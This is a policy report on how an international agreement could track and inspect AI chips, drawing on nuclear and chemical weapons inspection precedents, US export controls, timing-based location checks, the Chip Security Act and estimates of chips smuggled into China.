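States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors then count and measure the material, compare buildings with their plans, and leave cameras and seals behind. They visit most often where the material is most dangerous.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors focused on declared facilities, which left gaps even within a single site. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, they checked reactor fuel about twice a year while Iraqi scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors anywhere. The inspectors found a large program to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method that most experts had considered obsolete. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired into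 the air as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

Access of that kind depended on a military defeat, and a treaty between equals would not provide it. The IAEA instead asked states to voluntarily accept a broader agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose standard text dates from 1997. It requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial and other sensitive information. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

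Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA decides when to ask for a visit, so no government has to accuse another. Baker notes that visiting a suspect site is politically much easier than under the older agreements, and that inspectors make such visits much more often.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows that even an established inspectorate can quickly lose track of what it has verified. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran accepted the inspections in the 2015 deal in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how Iran kept to the deal at first and then gradually reduced its compliance.

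In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and that the only inspections in the quarter before November 2026 were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, is 440.9 kilograms. Under its guidelines, the agency should check such material every month. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026), Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the strikes. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA says it still does not know the plant's exact location.

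Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Iran's ambassador argues in PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical obstacle to inspections.

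Both sides have an interest in having their version believed, and it is hard to tell how much of Iran's refusal comes from fear of another attack and how much from a wish to hide its uranium. Either motive would be enough to keep inspectors out. Other governments may also notice that inspections did not protect Iran's declared sites from bombing, whether or not the inspectors' findings helped the attackers.

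Signing an agreement has not secured access for inspectors. In June 2026, the head of the IAEA said a new US–Iran deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported Tehran's position that key sites would stay off-limits until a final deal. Five months later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites.

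### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Unlike New START, it regularly brings foreign inspectors into private companies. Members declare any chemical weapons they hold and the commercial plants that make, process or use listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare a plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and check that it is not making anything banned.

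Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. It gives 48 hours' notice at plants with the more dangerous commercial chemicals and 120 hours at lower-risk plants. No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year at its lower-risk plants, however many such plants it has.

The convention also spells out managed access for challenge inspections, which any member can request in another. The host may:

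- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a room

A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern some other way. Most of these measures would work in a data center with little change, except that inspectors would sometimes need a computer switched on to test a chip.

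The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge team arrives in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so. The host can then keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours, but it must record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors may check them.

No state requested a challenge inspection in more than twenty-five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. When Syria was suspected of using chemical weapons, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead. A government that demands a challenge inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused state could also demand one in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but no one can tell from the record whether it does.

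The right to request challenge inspections would add little to the search for hidden data centers if governments are too cautious to use it. Inspectors would probably visit suspicious sites more often if they could do so on their own authority, as the IAEA can under the Additional Protocol.

### How US law admits inspectors to private plants

Private companies own the commercial plants that the OPCW inspects in the United States, and the Constitution protects these companies from unreasonable searches even when a treaty calls for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 tries to satisfy both the treaty and the Constitution. The US government first asks the owner or operator for consent, and if the company agrees, inspectors need no warrant. The company may refuse without giving a reason, and the next step then depends on the kind of inspection.

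| Inspection | What the government needs if the company refuses |
|---|---|
| Routine | An administrative warrant, for which it does not have to suspect the company of anything but has to justify the choice of plant |
| Challenge | A criminal search warrant, for which it has to show probable cause and describe the place and the things sought |

Once a judge has issued the warrant, anyone who willfully obstructs the inspection breaks the law. The Act also lets companies sue the US government, rather than a foreign inspector or an international organization, for certain harms that inspectors cause.

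The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security interests, although the convention gives members no general right to refuse a challenge inspection. As a condition of ratification, the Senate also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. A similar rule for chips would prevent an inspectorate from taking them to a neutral country for testing.

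Congress would have to pass a new law for data centers, but it could copy much of this one. To get an administrative warrant, the government usually has to show that it chose the site by neutral criteria, and a random public draw from a registry is about as neutral as a choice can be. The Bureau of Industry and Security already arranges and escorts OPCW inspections of private plants.

Permission to search an undeclared data center would be harder to get. The evidence against it might be a rival's satellite images or a spy's report, and the rival might not want to show either to an American judge. The US government might choose not to ask its own court for permission to search an American company on behalf of a rival such as China, using evidence it could not fully explain.

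Delay is another problem. If an operator with missing chips refuses consent and the government needs two days to get a warrant, the operator could use those days to bring the chips back. The law could limit this by making a movement freeze binding even on operators who refuse consent. It would also have to settle whose consent counts in a shared data center, where one company owns the building and another keeps its servers in a locked cage.

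### Why the United States rejected biological inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Members are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting each other. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program while it was a member, until defectors exposed it. In the 1990s, members began to draft a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

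In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text would not fix it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because small, ordinary facilities can make biological weapons, and that they would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The United States thus considered the protocol both too weak and too intrusive, an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

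American drug companies opposed intrusive visits, whereas the chemical industry's trade association supported the chemical convention and helped shape its inspection rules. Technology explains part of the difference. A chemical plant usually has to make large amounts to matter militarily, while a small culture of microbes can be valuable as both a weapon and a commercial secret. Counting chips is more like the chemical case, because quantity matters and inspectors don't need to learn what is inside a model. An agreement that limited what developers could train would bring inspectors closer to trade secrets, which is what worried the drug companies. In either case, governments would do well to involve data center operators before drafting the rules.

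### What the case studies conclude

Baker reviews agreements on nonproliferation, missile limits and nuclear tests and finds that the strongest widely used verification system in each area had no known major failures. States are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under these systems, and inspectors or intelligence agencies detected all of them. Earlier and weaker systems failed, especially at finding undeclared nuclear plants.

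Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, states could reduce the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to levels they managed in nuclear arms control. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to start a limited verification system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly if they later wanted a stronger one. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

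Baker's conclusion is conditional and mainly concerns monitoring through mechanisms built into chips, though the inspections would have nuclear precedents. Baker also expects states to be less willing to bear the burden of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they take AI's dangers more seriously. The track record may also undercount failures, because successful cheating goes undetected. It describes how well inspectors detected violations when they had access, but New START and the inspections in Iran broke down because inspectors lost access.

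Wasil and colleagues compare five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls. They conclude that any international AI agreement will probably have to be built on effective verification. They expect states that see a greater danger to accept more openness. They also find that agreements tend to give leading powers extra influence, and that the IAEA and OPCW attract members by helping them use nuclear technology and chemistry peacefully.

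Some past agreements illustrate the risk of making decisions by consensus. Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to Wassenaar's control lists, and the New START commission could do nothing once Russia refused to meet. A chip agreement would have to revise its definition of an AI chip every few years, and perhaps lower its reporting threshold. If every member had to agree to these changes, a single member could block them and let the rules go out of date without formally breaking them.

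Five cases can suggest such lessons but not establish them. Wasil and colleagues chose well-known agreements, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one worked better than another.

### Which lessons hold for AI chips

New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, while one large data center can hold more than 100,000 AI chips. Identifiers and random checks still work at that scale, but reporting each movement separately would be much harder. One total announced in the early years of New START was about 2,200 notifications. If 5 percent of 10 million chips failed each year, operators would have to report nearly 1,400 failures a day. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for reporting because it covers goods that companies make by the ton. It requires yearly totals above a threshold and lets inspectors examine the detailed records on site.

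A more serious difference is that chips leave no radioactive traces. Nuclear inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium in a building long after the equipment has gone. An emptied data center still has its transformers and cooling, but these show only that it could have run many computers. The lesson from Iraq about undeclared sites therefore applies even more strongly to chips, although particle sampling, one of the best tools to come out of that experience, does not work for them. Delay also does more harm, since a chemical team that waits outside for 108 hours may still find residues, while a chip inspector may find nothing unless someone has watched the exits.

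An interruption in inspections may be less dangerous with chips than with uranium if the agreement compares declared and hidden stocks, because chips lose value quickly and old ones would make up a small part of any country's computing power after a few years. But if the agreement bans everyone from reaching a certain level of AI capability, time does not help, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, chips that disappeared for 18 months could do work that would have needed five times as many chips at the start.

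The same speed makes Baker's gradual approach harder to follow. The Additional Protocol came about six years after the discoveries in Iraq. In that time, a threefold annual improvement would reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of more than 700. States could still start with a limited system, but they would have to agree on how to strengthen it before they found out where it failed.

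Chemical weapons inspectors have entered American companies' plants for decades, so private ownership does not by itself rule out inspection. But the US government did not usually consider those companies' technology vital to competing with the inspectors' home countries. The president's power to refuse an inspection would therefore matter far more for AI, and a rival would probably demand the same power.

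None of these differences would protect a chip agreement from an unrelated dispute. Russia cited the war in Ukraine and Iran cites military threats, and neither dispute began over a count. To prepare, states could require operators to keep filing hashes of their daily chip lists during a suspension. Returning inspectors could then ask for the lists and trace what had happened to each chip. An angry enough government could stop the filings too, as Russia did with its notifications, but the other side would at least know the date from which it could no longer trust the registry.

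## How exported AI chips are registered, located and checked today

Treaty inspectors lose their access when a government decides it has more to gain by keeping them out. American export officials have more leverage over the foreign companies they check, because a company that turns them away may not be able to buy more chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, and it checks some of the buyers it approves. These checks are the closest existing practice to the low-tech scheme, but their purpose is to keep chips away from certain users, while a treaty would have to count all of a rival's chips.

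### Visits to foreign buyers

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer before a sale or after delivery to confirm that the buyer is a real business, that the goods are where they should be, and that the buyer is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible, also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own admissions to look for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

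American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US law enforcement has few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its final user, and any of these firms could send it elsewhere. An officer who visits the first buyer might find a distributor that legitimately sold the chips months ago.

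According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, BIS has a relatively small budget for such visits and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully solve the problem. That sum has to cover controls on all products with both civilian and military uses. The study therefore recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports. Private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Even a visit may not be enough, since dummy servers were allegedly used to deceive Commerce Department auditors.

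Checks are hardest in China. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200. The rule in the Federal Register limits a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to US customers. It also requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the chips to go through a US testing laboratory before export. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that someone can redirect chips after they arrive, and that shell companies can hide who benefits. Laboratory testing can confirm what is in a shipment, but not where the chips are a year later, which a treaty inspectorate would need to know.

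### What trusted data centers would have reported

In October 2024, BIS extended its validated end-user program to data centers in certain countries. An operator in the program is vetted once, and American exporters can then ship to it under a general authorization. *Export license exception expanded*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that this spares exporters from applying for many separate licenses.

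Three months later, BIS set out much more detailed conditions as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. Under these conditions, an operator would have to:

- report twice a year how many chips of each type it had bought, transferred and installed, facility by facility
- account for chips that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold, and for those that had failed
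- report any theft, loss or tampering during shipment within 30 days
- keep its records for five years and produce them on request
- cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings

An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status and the easier route to new chips that came with it. Some operators would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, whereas the 2025 draft treaty would require 14 days' notice for any move.

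These reports would have covered much of what a registry needs, but operators would have had to give only the quantities and types of their chips, not the serial numbers. An operator could therefore have sent 1,000 chips to another country and replaced them with 1,000 new ones without changing the reported total.

The security conditions would also have complicated a visit by a rival's inspectors. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access to a data center and deny that access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country such as China. A Chinese inspector could therefore have entered only with an escort. That would suit managed access but make continuous monitoring by resident inspectors much more awkward.

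The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule was never enforced. The rule's conditions are therefore evidence of what American officials thought they could ask of a trusted operator, but not of how accurately operators would have reported or how many would have welcomed the auditors.

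### The 2026 plan for the largest orders

In March 2026, news reports described a Commerce Department plan that could have made inspections part of the largest chip sales. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* lists the reported tiers, measured in Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent.

| Size of order | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | A simplified export process |
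| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, an export license and some openness about operations |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, possible on-site inspections and perhaps national security assurances |

The plan never took effect. The department sent a draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on March 13, Freifeld of Reuters reported. A US official told Reuters that the supposed rule "was always a draft and remains a draft." Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the government website recorded the withdrawal without giving details.

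Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that after the leak, Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent, a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and a former Biden official called its license requirements too broad. These complaints were about the plan's worldwide reach and its effect on American exports. The withdrawal is not evidence that large buyers would have refused inspectors, because the plan ended before they had to decide.

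The rule BIS issued in November 2026 relies on licenses, reports and customer screening. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule also covers data centers worldwide that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes.

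Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Operators must count linked data centers together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting the work among buildings. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

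### Timing a chip's reply

Because visits are expensive, American lawmakers and researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
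3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If t is the delay in milliseconds:

maximum distance = 300 × t / 2 kilometers

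Suppose a company in southern Malaysia owns a registered chip, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most 600 kilometers from Singapore. The true distance is probably much less, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the chip needs some time to sign its reply. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away, would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer, so the test rules out Hainan, although it does not establish which building the chip is in.

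An owner can slow a reply down but can't speed it up. If the reply had taken 16 milliseconds, the maximum distance would be 2,400 kilometers, and the chip might be in Hainan, or in Malaysia with a slow connection. The server could send more messages and keep the fastest reply, or hand the task to a closer landmark. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the criticism that smugglers could deceive such a system with proxies or artificial delays. These tricks can only make a chip look farther away, so they could make the result useless but could not make a chip in Hainan appear to be within 600 kilometers of Singapore.

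Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Timing a chip's reply also reveals less to outsiders, because it discloses neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. If 98,000 of 100,000 chips reply promptly from the right region, inspectors can focus on the other 2,000.

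The owners of those 2,000 unresponsive chips may have done nothing wrong. CSIS notes that some data centers are disconnected from the internet for security, and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Someone still has to ask about unresponsive chips and sometimes inspect them in person.

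The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If smugglers could copy the key out of a chip, they could load it into an ordinary computer near the landmark and move the chip to another continent. The computer would sign each random number on time, and the server would record the chip as present. Forwarding the messages to the distant chip would not work, because the replies would arrive too late. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about the H100's key are important because a weakness in one chip's protection would probably affect every chip of that model, so a single discovery could undermine thousands of records. An inspector at the declared rack would find the chip missing even if the landmark had received correct, timely replies for months.

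### What remote checks would cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an early estimate that software-only location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia's chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

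CSIS gives a higher total. It likewise puts the firmware update at under $1 million, but adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, or about $25,000 per server. It also expects companies to spend money on audits, incident response and coordination between departments. The high estimate for the servers, $12.5 million, is less than 3 percent of the budget requested for BIS.

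CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Feldgoise and two colleagues in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of methods. It rates physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and locating a chip by timing its replies met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

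The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods cost with how many smuggled chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. One reason is that a landmark can query many more chips at little extra cost, while an inspectorate has to pay for each additional visit. CSET recommends timed replies as the main method, with physical inspections to investigate the leads they produce.

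This simulation is good evidence that an export agency with a small budget should not rely on visits alone, but weaker evidence of how well remote checks would work against a government. A simulation can cover millions of combinations of cost and smuggling, but it can't show how long a well-funded laboratory would need to extract a key. CSET warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and expects the method to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

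CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, so that industry could test several, and then let BIS decide whether to require one. It would also make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That organization would in effect keep a registry. IAPS likewise recommends combining timed replies with a registry. An accredited third party would run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

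### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with a means of verifying their location and to report credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year.

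That version does not require remote checks. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The objection is right about the text, but Commerce could still require surprise visits in the detailed rules.

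Industry appears less hostile to chip tracking in private than in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him that tracking was feasible. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia has said that its chips can already gather the necessary data.

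The bill's supporters have attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In early December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip export bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released a defense bill that would require businesses to track their chips. Chip tracking was not yet law when *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

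### Chinese objections

China made its most direct objection to tracking features in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

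Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to separate these two fears. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not resolve the complaint about location, since the purpose of the bill is to have chips' locations reported. A Chinese buyer would also have to trust that a firmware update from an American company did only what the company described.

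In July 2026, China's embassy in Washington condemned the addition of three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "politicising" trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu did not discuss location checks in the statement Chow quotes, so it is better evidence of opposition to export controls in general than to location checks.

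The Fudan University article makes a fuller case against inspections. It argues that the March 2026 plan could have let American officials enter data centers in other countries, examine the servers and read operating logs to see whether anyone had used the chips for military work or rented them to Chinese companies. In its view, this would make a data center in Europe or Southeast Asia a kind of American "enclave." Operators would have to disclose their customers, business models and model architectures, and would risk losing their customers' trust. The article also warns that location checks could bring research institutions in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators.

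Some of this is a forecast of how the US government might have used a rule it never published, but the objections would still matter in treaty negotiations. A treaty could address the article's complaint about "one-way transparency" by opening American data centers to inspection on equal terms. Reciprocity would do less to address the concerns about sovereignty and data security, because foreign officials would still enter each country's data centers. Inspectors who only counted chips and never read operating logs would avoid the most intrusive part of what the article describes.

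### From one-way checks to a treaty

Foreign buyers make large concessions to get American chips. The Fudan article notes that the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. A visit from a BIS officer is a small concession for a company that depends on the next shipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that buyers may even benefit from location reports, which should make it easier for honest owners to prove where their chips are.

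The same bargain would not work between the United States and China. American officials count chips in other countries, but no foreign officials count chips in the United States. The United States also can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, and China now gets more of its AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia. Each government would have to admit inspectors in order to learn about the other, and the export system doesn't show whether either would.

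A treaty would also require more precise location checks. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and knowing that it is within 600 kilometers of a landmark can be enough to tell. Treaty inspectors would need to know whether the chip was still in its declared building. If a state moved chips to a hidden site 20 kilometers away, their replies would take only about 0.13 milliseconds longer, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. A chip might also take a millisecond to sign its reply, which would add 150 kilometers to the maximum distance. Inspectors would therefore need very precise timing and a landmark in or beside the building, and they would need access to install and check the equipment.

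BIS can rely on an American chipmaker to record which key belongs to which chip, but a Chinese verifier would have reason to fear that the company, under pressure from the US government, had made duplicate keys so that ordinary computers could respond in place of chips that were somewhere else. American verifiers would have the same worry about Huawei. Inspectors from both sides could watch the factory create the keys, but they would have to rely on visits for chips already in use.

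*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export controls offer a chance to test methods for broader AI agreements. The practical experience carries over to such agreements better than the bargain behind export controls does. BIS could learn how often honest operators' records contain mistakes, how many chips fail to respond on an ordinary day, and how long it takes to resolve a discrepancy. The United States could also learn something about reciprocity by inviting officials from a friendly buyer, such as the Emirates, to count the chips in an American data center under the same rules.

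## How many chips could escape a registry

Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China despite American export controls. A new registry would start without a reliable record of where those chips are, and it would also have to cover the chips that Chinese companies make. Estimates of the number of smuggled and Chinese-made chips give a rough idea of how incomplete a first inventory could be.

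### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large batches from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they consider this data patchy and probably unreliable.

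Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for a longer period, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives a median of 700,000.

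The estimate of smuggled compute depends most on the allowance for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of the diverted compute, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, about 190,000 at 80 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

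The total for known cases is also uncertain, because almost 90 percent of the 282,000 comes from two unproven cases. One is the Supermicro prosecution, in which the lead defendant has pleaded not guilty. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI's model allows that none of those 50,000 went to China.

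Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. It could be Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 physical chips, or Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, or about 378,000 physical chips. Epoch AI is more likely because Tavenner gives the figure in chips, not H100-equivalents, and mentions Epoch AI's model.

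These estimates support each other less than their similar results suggest. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its market model from them. All three also rely on many of the same news reports.

### What they imply for a first inventory

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. If all of them stayed off the registry, the untracked share would be twice the 1.5 percent that Plan A allows with its target of tracking 98.5 percent. But China could declare them. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so owners have less to fear from their own government than from American sanctions. A treaty could encourage owners to declare their chips by promising not to punish past smuggling.

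The Chinese government may already know where many of the chips are. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) describes a report that the Ministry of State Security set up a working group to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If so, the government could quickly produce a fairly complete list, or hide chips more skillfully than private smugglers could. Detection rates for ordinary fraud would then be a poor guide to how much smuggling remains hidden.

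Inventories in other countries would provide a partial check. If Malaysia and Singapore, for example, checked how many of the chips Nvidia had shipped to them were still there, the number missing would set a rough upper limit on how many had gone on to China. Some smuggling routes can also be reconstructed years later. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

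Many owners probably hold few chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If the average buyer held 300, Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips would imply more than 1,500 owners. An inspection at delivery might not show where the chips end up. Epoch AI includes one order for 2,400 H100s among its smuggling cases, even though the order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

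### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records would not include chips China has made for itself. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production combined. Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on competition with China that Chinese chips were less powerful and harder to obtain than American ones. But domestic production matters more as legal imports shrink.

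Inspectors could reconstruct part of past chip production from foreign records. Grunewald and Fist note that TSMC made some of Huawei's AI chips and China's SMIC made others. TSMC could report how many it made, but inspectors would need SMIC's own records for the rest. Records of specialized memory sales by South Korean and American firms would also help set an upper limit on the total, except for chips made with Chinese or stockpiled memory. If inspectors could estimate a past output of 1 million H100-equivalents only to within 10 percent, they could be off by 100,000.

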